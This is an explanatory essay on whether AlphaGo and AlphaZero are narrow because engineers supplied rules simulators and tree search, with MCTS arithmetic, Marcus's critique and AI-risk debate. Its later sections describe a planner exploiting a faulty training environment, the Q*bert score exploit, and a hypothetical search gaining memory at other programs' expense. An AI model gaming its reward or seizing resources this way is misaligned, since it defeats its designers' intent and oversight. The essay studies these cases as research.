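# Are AlphaGo and AlphaZero narrow because engineers supplied the game rules and the tree search?

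## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero use the rules of their games, 2016 to 2017

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AlphaGo plays Go, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaZero, from late 2017, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs plan by working through possible continuations of the game before each move and playing the move that comes out best. Both play only board games, so they are natural examples for anyone who thinks an AI system can plan extremely well in one domain and stay inside it. The objection is that DeepMind's engineers wrote the rules of each game into the program, and that the planning runs on this hand-written code. If this code keeps the programs narrow, then the engineers imposed that narrowness, and AlphaGo and AlphaZero are poor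 evidence that planning ability stays narrow when nobody confines it.

The word "narrow" can refer to two properties. A system is *narrow in competence* if it performs well only at the task it trained on. It is *narrow in scope* if it considers only actions and effects inside the task. A Go program with narrow scope considers only the stones on the board, not the computer it runs on, the operators who can switch it off, or whether its opponent is getting tired. A system can have one property without the other. A chess player with no other talents is narrow in competence, but may still try to unnerve an opponent by staring. A program that played fifty board games at expert level, always by searching through legal moves, would be fairly broad in competence but narrow in scope. Scope matters more for the safety of strong planners, because a planner that never considers its off switch cannot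 plan to stop people from using it.

### The rules as a program

Go, chess and shogi are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes such a game with a few functions. A(s) is the set of legal moves in position s, where the position includes whose turn it is. f(s, a) is the position that results when the player makes move a. r(s) is the result, which is zero until the game ends. A *rules simulator* is code that computes these functions exactly. It takes a position and a move and returns the next position, the legal moves, and the result if the game is over. This code is short for Go. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* that a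 programmer can write it quickly.

In principle the simulator already settles how to play perfectly. Start from finished games, whose results it computes, and work backwards. The value of any earlier position to the player whose turn it is equals

v\*(s) = the largest value of −v\*(f(s, a)) over all legal moves a

with a minus sign because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Nobody can carry this calculation through for a full game. With b legal moves per position and d moves per game there are about b^d possible sequences, and Silver and colleagues put b and d at roughly 35 and 80 for chess and 250 and 150 for Go.

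A program can therefore examine only a tiny part of the tree of continuations and must estimate the rest. AlphaGo and its successors do this with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a method that explores continuations one at a time, visits promising moves more often, and then plays a move it has visited often. The estimates come from neural networks. A *policy network* estimates which moves in a position are promising, and a *value network* estimates how likely a win is. The policy estimates reduce the breadth of the search, and the value estimates reduce its depth because the program no longer has to follow every line to the end of the game.

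### One search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses one network for both policy and value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this network takes a position s and returns a pair (p, v). Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The arithmetic below is easier if v is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that an even position has the value 0.5.

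The search builds a tree whose root is the current position on the board. The other nodes are positions that could follow, and each edge is a move. For every move the program stores three numbers: N, the number of times the search has gone through that move; Q, the average value the search has found below that move; and P, the probability the network gave the move when the search first reached the position. One trip down the tree and back up is a *simulation*, and during training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move it played.

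A simulation begins with *selection*. At each position the program takes the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

and ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from that position together. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use 1.25 and say that they took over AlphaZero's constants for board games. (Their full formula adds a term to c that grows with the number of visits, but after 800 visits it still comes to only about 0.04.)

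Selection continues down the tree until it reaches a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. In the *expansion* step, the simulator computes the new position and the program adds it to the tree. In the *evaluation* step, the network takes this position and returns p and v. The probabilities p become the P values of the new position's moves, and v estimates the outcome of the game from there. If the simulator determines that the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of v. The *backup* step then carries the value up the path to the root, adding one visit to each move on the path and including the new value in that move's average Q. The value flips at alternate levels, from v to 1 − v on the shifted scale, so that the search picks the opponent's replies by what is good for the opponent.

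Take a position with two legal moves, A and B, after ten simulations. The network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The search has gone through A eight times, with an average value of 0.50, and through B twice, with an average of 0.62. The square root of ten is about 3.16, so the scores are

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3.16 / (1 + 8) ≈ 0.81

B: 0.62 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3.16 / (1 + 2) ≈ 1.02

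and the eleventh simulation goes through B. Below B it follows a reply by the opponent that is already in the tree, and then a further move that is not. The simulator computes the position after that move and returns a finished game, won by the player who chose B. The value is therefore 1, with no estimate involved, and B's average rises to (0.62 + 0.62 + 1) / 3, or about 0.75.

On the next simulation B leads again, by about 1.06 to 0.82. If the game had not been over and the network had given the new position a value of 0.2, B's average would have dropped to 0.48 and its score to 0.79, and the search would have gone back to A.

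When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move by visit count. If the search in the example stopped after eleven simulations, it would favour A, which has eight visits to B's three, even though B has the better average. An average over three visits can depend on one lucky line, and Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo uses visit counts because they are less sensitive to outliers. A full search is much less likely to favour the move with the lower average. If the averages stayed at 0.50 and 0.75, the formula would send roughly 700 of 800 simulations through B.

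### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first estimates are no better than guesses. It improves through *self-play*, which is training on games in which the same network and search choose the moves for both sides. During these games the program draws moves at random, with probabilities that follow the visit counts, so it sometimes plays a move other than the most visited one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* gives the rule for AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that came just before AlphaZero. The probability of a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a "temperature" set to 1 for the first thirty moves, which keeps the openings varied. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root for the same purpose.

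Each position from such a game yields two things for the network to learn from. One is π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The other is z, the final result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. Silver and colleagues then adjust the network's weights to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate v towards the result that actually followed. The logarithmic term pulls the move probabilities p towards the visit shares π. In the example above, the network first gave B a probability of 0.3, and a full search would have put almost nine tenths of its visits there. After training on that position the network gives B a higher probability, and the next search that reaches a similar position spends its first simulations in a better place.

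The search turns the network's rough guesses into a better choice of move, and training brings the guesses closer to that choice. After enough training, the network plays well even with the search switched off. For the 2017 paper, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

All the information about the game in this loop comes from the simulator. The loop uses no human games, and nobody labels positions as good or bad. The network learns that a line of play is good when that line leads to a position that the programmers' code scores as a win.

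### Where the rules and other game knowledge enter

The simulator has three functions inside the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues list them to explain what MuZero, AlphaZero's 2019 successor, replaced with a learned model.

The rules code computes the position after each simulated move. If a Go move captures eleven stones, the code removes exactly those eleven, as reliably forty moves into a line as on the first move. The positions in the search are therefore always correct, although the network's estimates of them can be wrong.

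AlphaZero uses the rules of chess to determine which moves are legal. Its chess network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable moves, while a typical position allows about 35. At every node in the search tree, the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the others, so no simulation includes an illegal move.

The search also uses the rules to detect the end of the game. At checkmate, it stops following the line and takes the true result, as it did for move B in the example. The deeper the search goes, and the closer the game is to its end, the more of the values in the tree are true results.

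The rules determine what the search can represent. Each edge in the tree is a legal move, each node is a board position, and each value is a forecast of the result. The tree cannot represent the opponent losing concentration or the operators stopping the match, however many simulations the program runs. AlphaZero's search is narrow in scope because its designers gave it only legal moves and board positions to search over. On this point, the objection describes the program correctly.

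Self-play also uses the rules outside the search tree. It needs a *training environment*, the program in which the system acts while it learns and from which it gets its observations and rewards. When AlphaZero finishes a search and chooses a move, this environment makes the move on the real board, checks whether the game is over and returns the result z. The environment therefore determines what the network can learn from. The simulator inside AlphaZero's search follows the same rules but has a different function, which is to let the program look ahead, so an engineer can remove the simulator and keep the environment.

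Even the rules in the environment are adapted for computers. Human Go players end a game by agreeing that it is decided and which stones are dead. Code can't rely on such an agreement, so Silver and colleagues scored over-long Go games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no judgement. As Jang explains to Dwarkesh, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection that connects only to its own stones. Stones that human players would consider dead count in full until they are captured. In chess and shogi, the team stopped games that exceeded a maximum length, based on typical game length, and recorded them as draws.

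The format of the network's input and output also contains knowledge of the game. AlphaZero receives a chess position as a stack of 119 *planes*, which are grids the same size as the board. Six planes show where one player's pieces are, one for each type of piece, six do the same for the opponent, and two mark repeated positions. These fourteen planes appear eight times, for the current position and the seven before it. Seven more planes hold the colour to play, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The last of these is included because fifty such moves make a draw. The designers chose these inputs using their knowledge of the rules of chess.

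The output has a similar design. For each of the 64 squares, the chess network has 73 planes: 56 for moves in a straight or diagonal line, from one to seven squares in eight directions, eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. This gives 4,672 moves. The encoding builds in much of how chess pieces move, but when Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves without this geometry, the final strength was almost the same, though training took slightly longer. They write that the algorithm worked with many reasonable encodings.

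The type of network also builds in assumptions about the game. AlphaZero uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a grid. This suits Go very well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are next to each other. It suits chess less well, since a pawn has special moves on certain ranks and a queen can cross the whole board at once. The engineers set the grid to 19 by 19 for Go, 9 by 9 for shogi and 8 by 8 for chess. They also scaled the random noise at the root of the search tree to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

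Finally, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of Go. Rotating and reflecting the board gives eight equivalent versions of every position, and the programs trained on all eight. During search, they rotated or reflected each position at random before the network evaluated it, so that biases in the network's estimates tended to average out. AlphaZero does neither, because chess and shogi do not have these symmetries.

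Short descriptions of AlphaZero often leave out some of the knowledge that engineers supplied. The abstract of the 2017 paper says the program has "no domain knowledge except the game rules", which omits the design of the network. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a textbook-length overview, lists the network design as an exception but omits the rules. The list in the Methods section of the AlphaZero paper is more reliable, and its most important entry is the simulator, because the search cannot run without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2017)*, a survey, notes that AlphaGo Zero can generate unlimited training data because it has precise rules, and that the method does not carry over directly to healthcare, robotics or self-driving cars, which usually have nothing comparable.

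### What changed from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The AlphaGo of 2016 contained much more human knowledge than its successors. Within two years DeepMind took most of it out.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Go | Go | Chess, shogi, Go |
| Human games in training | Yes | No | No |
| Handcrafted Go features | Yes | No | No |
| Random playouts in the search | Yes | No | No |
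| Use of board symmetry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One combined network | One combined network for each game |
| Rules simulator in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. The team used the improved copy to generate 30 million new positions, each from a different game, and trained a value network on them to predict the winner. They used separate games because successive positions in one game differ by only one stone and share the same result, and a network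 trained on whole games had memorised the results without learning to judge new positions. The original policy network still worked better in the search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves" while the improved copy concentrated on a single best move.

The input to AlphaGo's policy network included handcrafted features. Only a few of its 48 planes showed the stones. Others gave the number of liberties of each group (the empty points next to it), how many stones a move would capture, how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and whether it would win a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. Code filled these planes by trying out moves and checking the results, so the network received some look-ahead before the search started. A policy network of the same size with four planes instead of 48 predicted 47.6 per cent of human moves, compared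 with 55.4 per cent for the full version, and won only a quarter of its games against the full version when both played without search.

Random playouts were the older way to evaluate a position. From the position at the end of a simulation, a fast, crude policy played both sides until the game was over, and the simulator scored the final board. This policy predicted only 24 per cent of expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. AlphaGo gave the playout's result and the value network's estimate equal weight. Its Elo rating was 2,890 with both, 2,416 with playouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79 per cent of games. In 2016, a large share of AlphaGo's evaluation of positions therefore still came from using the rules to play games to the end.

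This version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. *Leveling the Playing Field (2019)*, a paper on fairness in contests between humans and AI, recounts AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the handcrafted features and the playouts. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The human games had given the first AlphaGo a fast start but were evidently not needed for strong play.

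AlphaZero also dropped the symmetries and most of the tuning for Go. AlphaGo Zero's search settings had been automatically optimised for Go, whereas AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the noise at the root. In the 2017 paper's 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported longer matches under conditions closer to tournament play. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, won 91.2 per cent against Elmo, and won 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero. The Go result bears on the symmetries because AlphaGo Zero had used them to draw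 eight training examples from each position, while AlphaZero drew only one. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

Nearly all the knowledge that DeepMind removed between AlphaGo and AlphaZero was about how to play well: human games, ladder features and playout patterns. The code of every version up to AlphaZero still contained the rules, meaning which moves exist, what they do and when somebody has won. *Search in Imperfect Information Games (2021)* describes this history as the removal of one limitation after another, which is a fair account of playing strength and generality. Because the rules stayed in the code, however, AlphaZero's strength shows that a planner can do without human advice, but not what a planner would be like if it also had to work out the rules.

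DeepMind described AlphaZero as "a single algorithm". The algorithm was the same for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Each network started from random weights, so nothing the chess network learned passed to the Go network. In the 2018 version, training took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. The chess network could not process a Go position, because its input is 119 planes of 8 by 8 and a Go position is encoded as 17 planes of 19 by 19.

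Changes much smaller than a new game can also cause trouble. In Go the second player receives extra points, the *komi*, to make up for moving second, and AlphaGo's value network had trained only on games with a komi of 7.5. Handicap games normally use a different komi, so when Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo in them, they kept the komi at 7.5 and changed the handicap system to fit the network. *Leveling the Playing Field* reports a critic's complaint that the later programs also could not handle variations of their games without further training. DeepMind did not dispute the general problem. Announcing the final results in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described AI systems of the time as "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". They argued that AlphaZero was a step towards overcoming this because one algorithm had learned three games.

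This kind of narrowness comes from the value network's training, not from the simulator. A programmer can change the komi in the rules code by editing one number, and the search will then score finished games correctly under the new rule. But the value network will still evaluate positions as if the komi were 7.5, because it was trained only on games with that komi.

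## The objection that engineers built the narrowness in, from 2018

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as a program that had learned Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that engineers had put a good deal of structure into the AlphaGo programs, and that this structure accounted for part of their strength and also tied each of them to one game. His argument is mainly about competence. In the debate on the risks of advanced AI, a similar claim about scope is more common: a chess program never considers anything outside chess because its programmers gave it nothing else to consider.

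### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

Marcus puts the ingredients of any mind, natural or artificial, into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for the built-in formats in which the system represents things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. The function f has no specified form, so it can't give numerical results. Marcus uses it to ask how much of a system's ability comes from the first three variables and how much from experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero, perhaps just a procedure that adjusts a network's weights after a reward. Marcus cites theoretical results that no learner can be a complete blank slate. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, for instance, every learning algorithm generalises from its examples in its own way, and no way is best for all problems.

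AlphaGo and its successors are a long way from zero on this count. Marcus counts the tree search under both a and r, the board and the rules under r, and AlphaGo Zero's use of rotations and reflections under a and k. Even the decision to leave the rotations out for chess presumably took human knowledge of chess. (Marcus calls the programs collectively "AlphaStar", a name that DeepMind later gave to a different program, for the video game StarCraft II.)

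Marcus writes that these features "lock the system to one particular realization of one particular game". A person who plays Go can also say whether a position is symmetrical, suggest a move that deliberately loses territory, or play on a board of another size. AlphaZero could do none of this without new training. People also learn the rules of new games quickly, whereas programmers had to write them into AlphaZero.

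This describes AlphaZero correctly but doesn't identify which feature locks it to one game. It could be the rules code, the network's design or its training. The komi example suggests that the rules code is not the main obstacle, since a programmer can easily edit it, but the network would still be trained for the old game.

An earlier DeepMind system, which learned to play Atari video games, helps separate these possibilities. Marcus lists four respects in which it was closer to a blank slate. It had no programmed rules, no tree search, and no game-specific additions to its training data, such as rotated boards. It represented the game using only the pixels on the screen, the score, and the moves of a joystick with a fire button. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed, and did not report it, but he offers no evidence. A more careful inference is that if the Atari system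 could not have reached top-level Go, then AlphaGo's extra structure explains part of its extra strength.

That seems sound about strength, but not about narrowness. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, and learning one game did not make a network good at the others. So an agent with no coded rules, no tree search and hardly any game-specific design was about as narrow in competence as AlphaGo.

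Atari games as DeepMind used them mostly reward short-term tactics, while Go, chess and shogi have so many possible continuations that they call for something like tree search. Marcus therefore predicted that one system for both would likely need "a broader set of innate machinery than either system used on its own". MuZero contradicted this in 2019 by playing both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. Marcus also thought that tasks further from board games would need still other machinery, such as operations on grammatical trees for language, or a theory of mind for games like Diplomacy, in which players form coalitions.

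Marcus's paper calls for more built-in structure, so it does not argue that such structure always makes a system narrow. Its list of candidates includes representations of objects, places and causes, which are useful in almost any task. Only machinery made for one game restricts a system to that game. Marcus also suggests that people probably learn to look ahead in games by combining a grasp of time, causality and other people's intentions. If so, another system might learn through training the look-ahead that engineers wrote into AlphaZero.

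### Doubts about problems without a simulator

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that he was "not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily" and that games are "a very, very unusual thing." Games are unusual partly because they have a clear goal. AlphaZero only had to win, but a self-driving car's goal can't be stated so simply. Domingos's example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed to engage people on Twitter and ended up posting racist insults because they did so effectively.

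The same article quotes two researchers whose doubts concern the simulator more directly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulation can model basic physics for a robot arm but misses the details of how surfaces touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap requires practice in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that a perfect model of an environment is very different from an estimated one, especially when reality is complex.

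These doubts are about performance. Someone who shares them will expect a planner with a learned model to do worse than AlphaZero, because the model's predictions will contain errors that the coded rules don't. It doesn't follow that such a planner would consider things outside the game.

### Chess programs in the debate on AI risk

The question of scope came up in a dispute about whether intelligent systems must have goals. An old argument for worry starts from *coherence*, which means making choices that follow certain rules of consistency. Anyone who breaks these rules could have done better in at least one situation without doing worse in any other. A very intelligent system would presumably correct such errors, so it should look as if it maximises *expected utility*, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

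Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion is nearly empty. If h is everything that has happened so far, we can define for any system a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the system would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The system then maximises U perfectly, whatever it does. Even a robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser by this definition, though nobody would say that it pursues a goal. Shah concluded that intelligence alone does not imply goals, and that the familiar worries apply to systems that do have them. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, the classic statement of those worries, argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect their goals and acquire resources because this helps with almost any aim.

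In the comments below the post, one reader noted that Omohundro's motivating example is a chess program. Chess and Go programs had since become superhuman, yet none had tried to shut down other programs on its computer to free up processing power. The reader thought a theory that couldn't explain this was not much use. Another commenter answered that a tree search over chess moves would never find such an action, though a chess program produced by artificial evolution might. According to a later comment, the reason is that the programmers had hard-coded a small imaginary universe that contains only chess. Nobody could do the same for a goal such as making as many diamonds as possible in the physical universe.

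A commenter replied to this version of the objection, which concerns scope, by pointing out that a search runs on a real computer and uses its memory, which can affect other programs. If some way of playing happened to leave the search with more resources as a side effect, its evaluations would become more accurate and it would win more often, so training would reinforce that way of playing. This could happen without the program representing the other programs or having an action that refers to them. The commenter had in mind, as a precedent, a tic-tac-toe contest in which an evolved player made the board so large that its opponents crashed.

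The reply describes a possibility, and the exchange contains no case of a tree search doing this. The reply's author allowed that the benefit might be only noise to AlphaZero's network, and that the effect was more plausible if the network itself directed the growth of the tree. Another participant objected that the story depends on details of memory management and that a simple limit on memory would prevent it. Still, the reply identifies a real gap in the claim that a hard-coded universe confines the program. The rules simulator limits what the tree can contain, but the value network learns from game results, so anything that affects those results can affect its estimates.

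Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes *agentic planning* from *strategic awareness*. A system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all do this. A system has strategic awareness if its models also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person, and would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because "its models are limited to the Go board".

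Strategic awareness requires much more than broad scope. A Go program that took account of its opponent's tiredness would no longer be narrow in scope, but it might still represent nothing about off switches or computing power. A planner's lack of strategic awareness is therefore weak evidence that it is narrow in scope. Carlsmith also doesn't explain why AlphaGo's models cover only the board. The simulator does so because engineers wrote it that way, but MuZero learns its model, and the passage that counts MuZero as a planner doesn't address whether it is strategically aware.

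Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, mentions the simulated Go board as an example of an artificially defined environment. He argues that once a system acts in the real world, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine with a fixed objective becomes dangerous there. His argument is a reason to care whether planners stay inside their domains, but it doesn't help decide which part of AlphaGo keeps it confined to Go.

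The dispute continued in February 2026, when the post *Chess bots do not have goals* appeared on LessWrong. The post points out that a chess program doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes, seek out more games, or respond to an illegal move by insisting that it has won. It can't consider such things, however large its network or long its training, because the training environment never rewarded them. Any neurons that dealt with the real world would be unavailable for chess and "therefore a waste of compute". On this account, the narrowness comes from training, and the simulator hardly matters.

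A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued instead that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could list every move in advance and check that none is harmful. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model has an enormous range of outputs, but in the author's opinion, training it to play chess would not give it a desire to win.

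AlphaZero can't settle this disagreement because its search uses hand-written rules, its training environment contains only the game, and it outputs only moves. Any one of these would be enough to explain why it does nothing except play.

### The argument and its rival

Applied to scope, the objection has four premises.

1. AlphaGo and AlphaZero plan at a superhuman level and consider only actions and effects inside their games.
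2. Their search runs over a rules simulator, which engineers wrote and which can produce only legal moves, board positions and results.
3. The simulator is the reason why they are narrow.
4. Planners for the real world will have to learn how it works, because nobody can write an exact simulator of it.

The conclusion is that AlphaGo and AlphaZero are not evidence that planners for the real world will stay narrow. The first two premises describe the programs correctly, and the fourth is close to what Finn and Bengio said about robotics and other complex settings. The disagreement is about the third premise, which can mean two things.

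The strong form of the objection is that the simulator inside the search is what keeps these systems narrow, so replacing it with a learned model should make them broader. The weak form is that a simulator guarantees narrowness, but without one, how narrow a system is depends on the breadth of its training environment. The rival explanation is that learned planning is itself a source of narrowness, because training keeps only what helps to predict reward. *Chess bots do not have goals* contains a brief version of this explanation in its remark about wasted compute.

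Even the weak form is enough to remove most of AlphaZero's value as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that planners tend to stay narrow when nobody confines them. An observation changes the odds of H by the factor

P(observation | H) / P(observation | not H)

If the simulator guarantees that AlphaZero's search stays on the board, both probabilities are 1, and so is the factor. People should have expected the search to stay on the board whether or not they already believed H. Evidence about H has to come from systems without the guarantee, for which the three positions lead to different predictions.

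| Case | Strong form | Weak form | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, one game | Wider in scope than AlphaZero | Narrow, because the training environment contains only one game | Narrow, and the model leaves out even those parts of the game that do not help to predict reward |
| No search, one game | Wider, because no simulator confines the choice of move | Narrow, because the network has trained on only one game | Narrow, because only results in that game earn reward |
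| Given simulator, many games | Narrow in scope, with little transfer between games | Narrow in scope, but competent at many games | Narrow in scope, and competent only at what earned reward in training |
| Broad training | Broad, unless a hand-written simulator limits the search | About as broad as the training environment | Narrower than the training environment |

A learned model trained on a single game is the most direct test of the strong form. If such a system still considers nothing outside the game, the simulator was not necessary for the narrowness. The weak form and the rival explanation both predict this result, so it would not distinguish between them.

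AlphaZero's network learned its moves by imitating a search over the coded rules, so even when it plays without search, a defender of the strong form of the objection could say that it inherited the narrowness. A fair test requires a network that never relied on searching a simulator, even in training, such as the Atari system of 2015.

When a system searches over supplied simulators of many games, the simulators determine which games it can play, but how well it plays them can vary. Such a system is relevant to Marcus's claim that game-specific features lock a program to one game. If a single network played many games well, each with its own rules code, it would show that supplying the rules doesn't prevent a program from being good at many games.

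The weak form and the rival explanation differ in what they imply about broad training. A video game's screen might also show the temperature of the computer, which has no influence on the score. Under the weak form, a learned model may well represent the temperature because it is part of the training environment, whereas under the rival explanation, training discards it. If overheating crashed the game and lost the player points, the temperature would help to predict reward, and both would imply that the model includes it.

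### A fault in the program that runs the games

A learned model could take a planner outside the rules. Suppose a player has two moves, A and B. Under the official rules, A leads to a position worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and B loses at once. Because of a fault, the training environment records a win after B nine times in ten.

The first case is a planner like AlphaZero, whose search uses a separate and correct copy of the rules. B ends the game, so the search uses the true result, and B's average is exactly 0 however often the search tries it. The recorded wins don't affect that value. If the network gives both moves a probability of 0.5 and A's average stays at 0.6, AlphaZero's selection formula sends fewer than 30 of 800 simulations through B. Training then lowers B's probability to about 0.035, and the next search visits B roughly once.

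Now replace the rules code with a model fitted to recorded results. Whenever the system has played B, the record shows a win with probability 0.9 and a loss with probability 0.1. If training minimises the squared error, as AlphaZero's does for its value estimates, the model's prediction v for B should minimise

0.9 · (1 − v)² + 0.1 · (0 − v)²

This quantity is smallest at v = 0.9. If the search values A at 0.6 and B at 0.9, and the network again gives them equal probabilities, about 745 of 800 simulations go through B and the system plays it. Training then raises B's probability, and the system comes to play a losing move routinely because the program keeps recording wins.

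The two planners differ only if the training environment behaves differently from the rules code used in the search. If the environment had no fault, the learned model would converge on 0.6 and 0, and the two searches would agree. They would also agree if the fault were in the rules code and the engineers used that code for both the environment and the search, because the simulator would then return the false wins too. AlphaZero's simulator and environment follow the same rules, so replacing the simulator with a learned model should not by itself reveal anything new.

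The system must also play B in recorded games, preferably many times, before the model can learn that B is rewarded. With two moves to choose from, random early play soon produces such games. It's much harder if the fault appears only after one particular sequence of five moves. With 35 legal moves in each position, random play from the right starting point would produce that sequence about once in 52 million (35⁵) attempts. AlphaZero's entire chess training in 2017 took 44 million games. Without data on B, the model predicts its result from similar moves, most of which lose.

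The correct simulator protects the first planner only because B ends the game. A rules simulator guarantees the values in the tree only where the search reaches the end of the game. If the official rules let the game continue after B in a lost position, the search would use the value network to evaluate that position. AlphaZero's value network trains on the results that the environment recorded, so given enough games it could learn a value near 0.9 for the position. The search would then choose B, even though every move and position in its tree was correct. The reply about memory use in the comments on Shah's post relies on the same mechanism.

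Choosing B is also a modest widening. The second planner's choices depend on an effect that the official rules don't contain, but its model predicts only that B wins and need not represent the program, the fault or the people who might repair it. This result is consistent with all three positions. Under the strong form, a learned model is expected to take in effects outside the rules. Under the weak form, the fault is part of the training environment, and under the rival explanation, the model keeps the effect because it predicts reward. An exploited fault therefore shows that the system is no longer limited to the official rules, but not how far beyond them it would go.

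Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter documented a real case in *Back to Basics* (2018). They trained networks on Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations of a network's weights and shifts towards those that score well. In the game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing every cube's colour. One network completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the next level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points. This network had no model and did no search, so the case supports only the part of the example about training on results. The game program departed from its intended rules, and the network found the departure through exploration. A search over hand-written code for the intended rules would have had no reason to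 make those jumps.

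## MuZero in 2019: the same search with learned rules

In 2019 DeepMind replaced the rules simulator in AlphaZero's search with a learned model. The new program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. Until then, DeepMind had separate algorithms for the board games and the video games, but no single algorithm for both (Fortune, 2020). MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search and trains on one game at a time, and it differs mainly in where the rules used in the search come from, so it can test the strong form of the objection.

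### Three functions in place of the simulator

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks. Schrittwieser and colleagues define them as

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The *representation function* h takes the observations up to the present, o₁ to oₜ, and turns them into a *hidden state* s₀, which is a block of numbers. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and returns the next hidden state and a prediction r of the immediate reward. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. (In the AlphaGo paper, f stood for the rules function that computes the next position. In MuZero, g has that job.)

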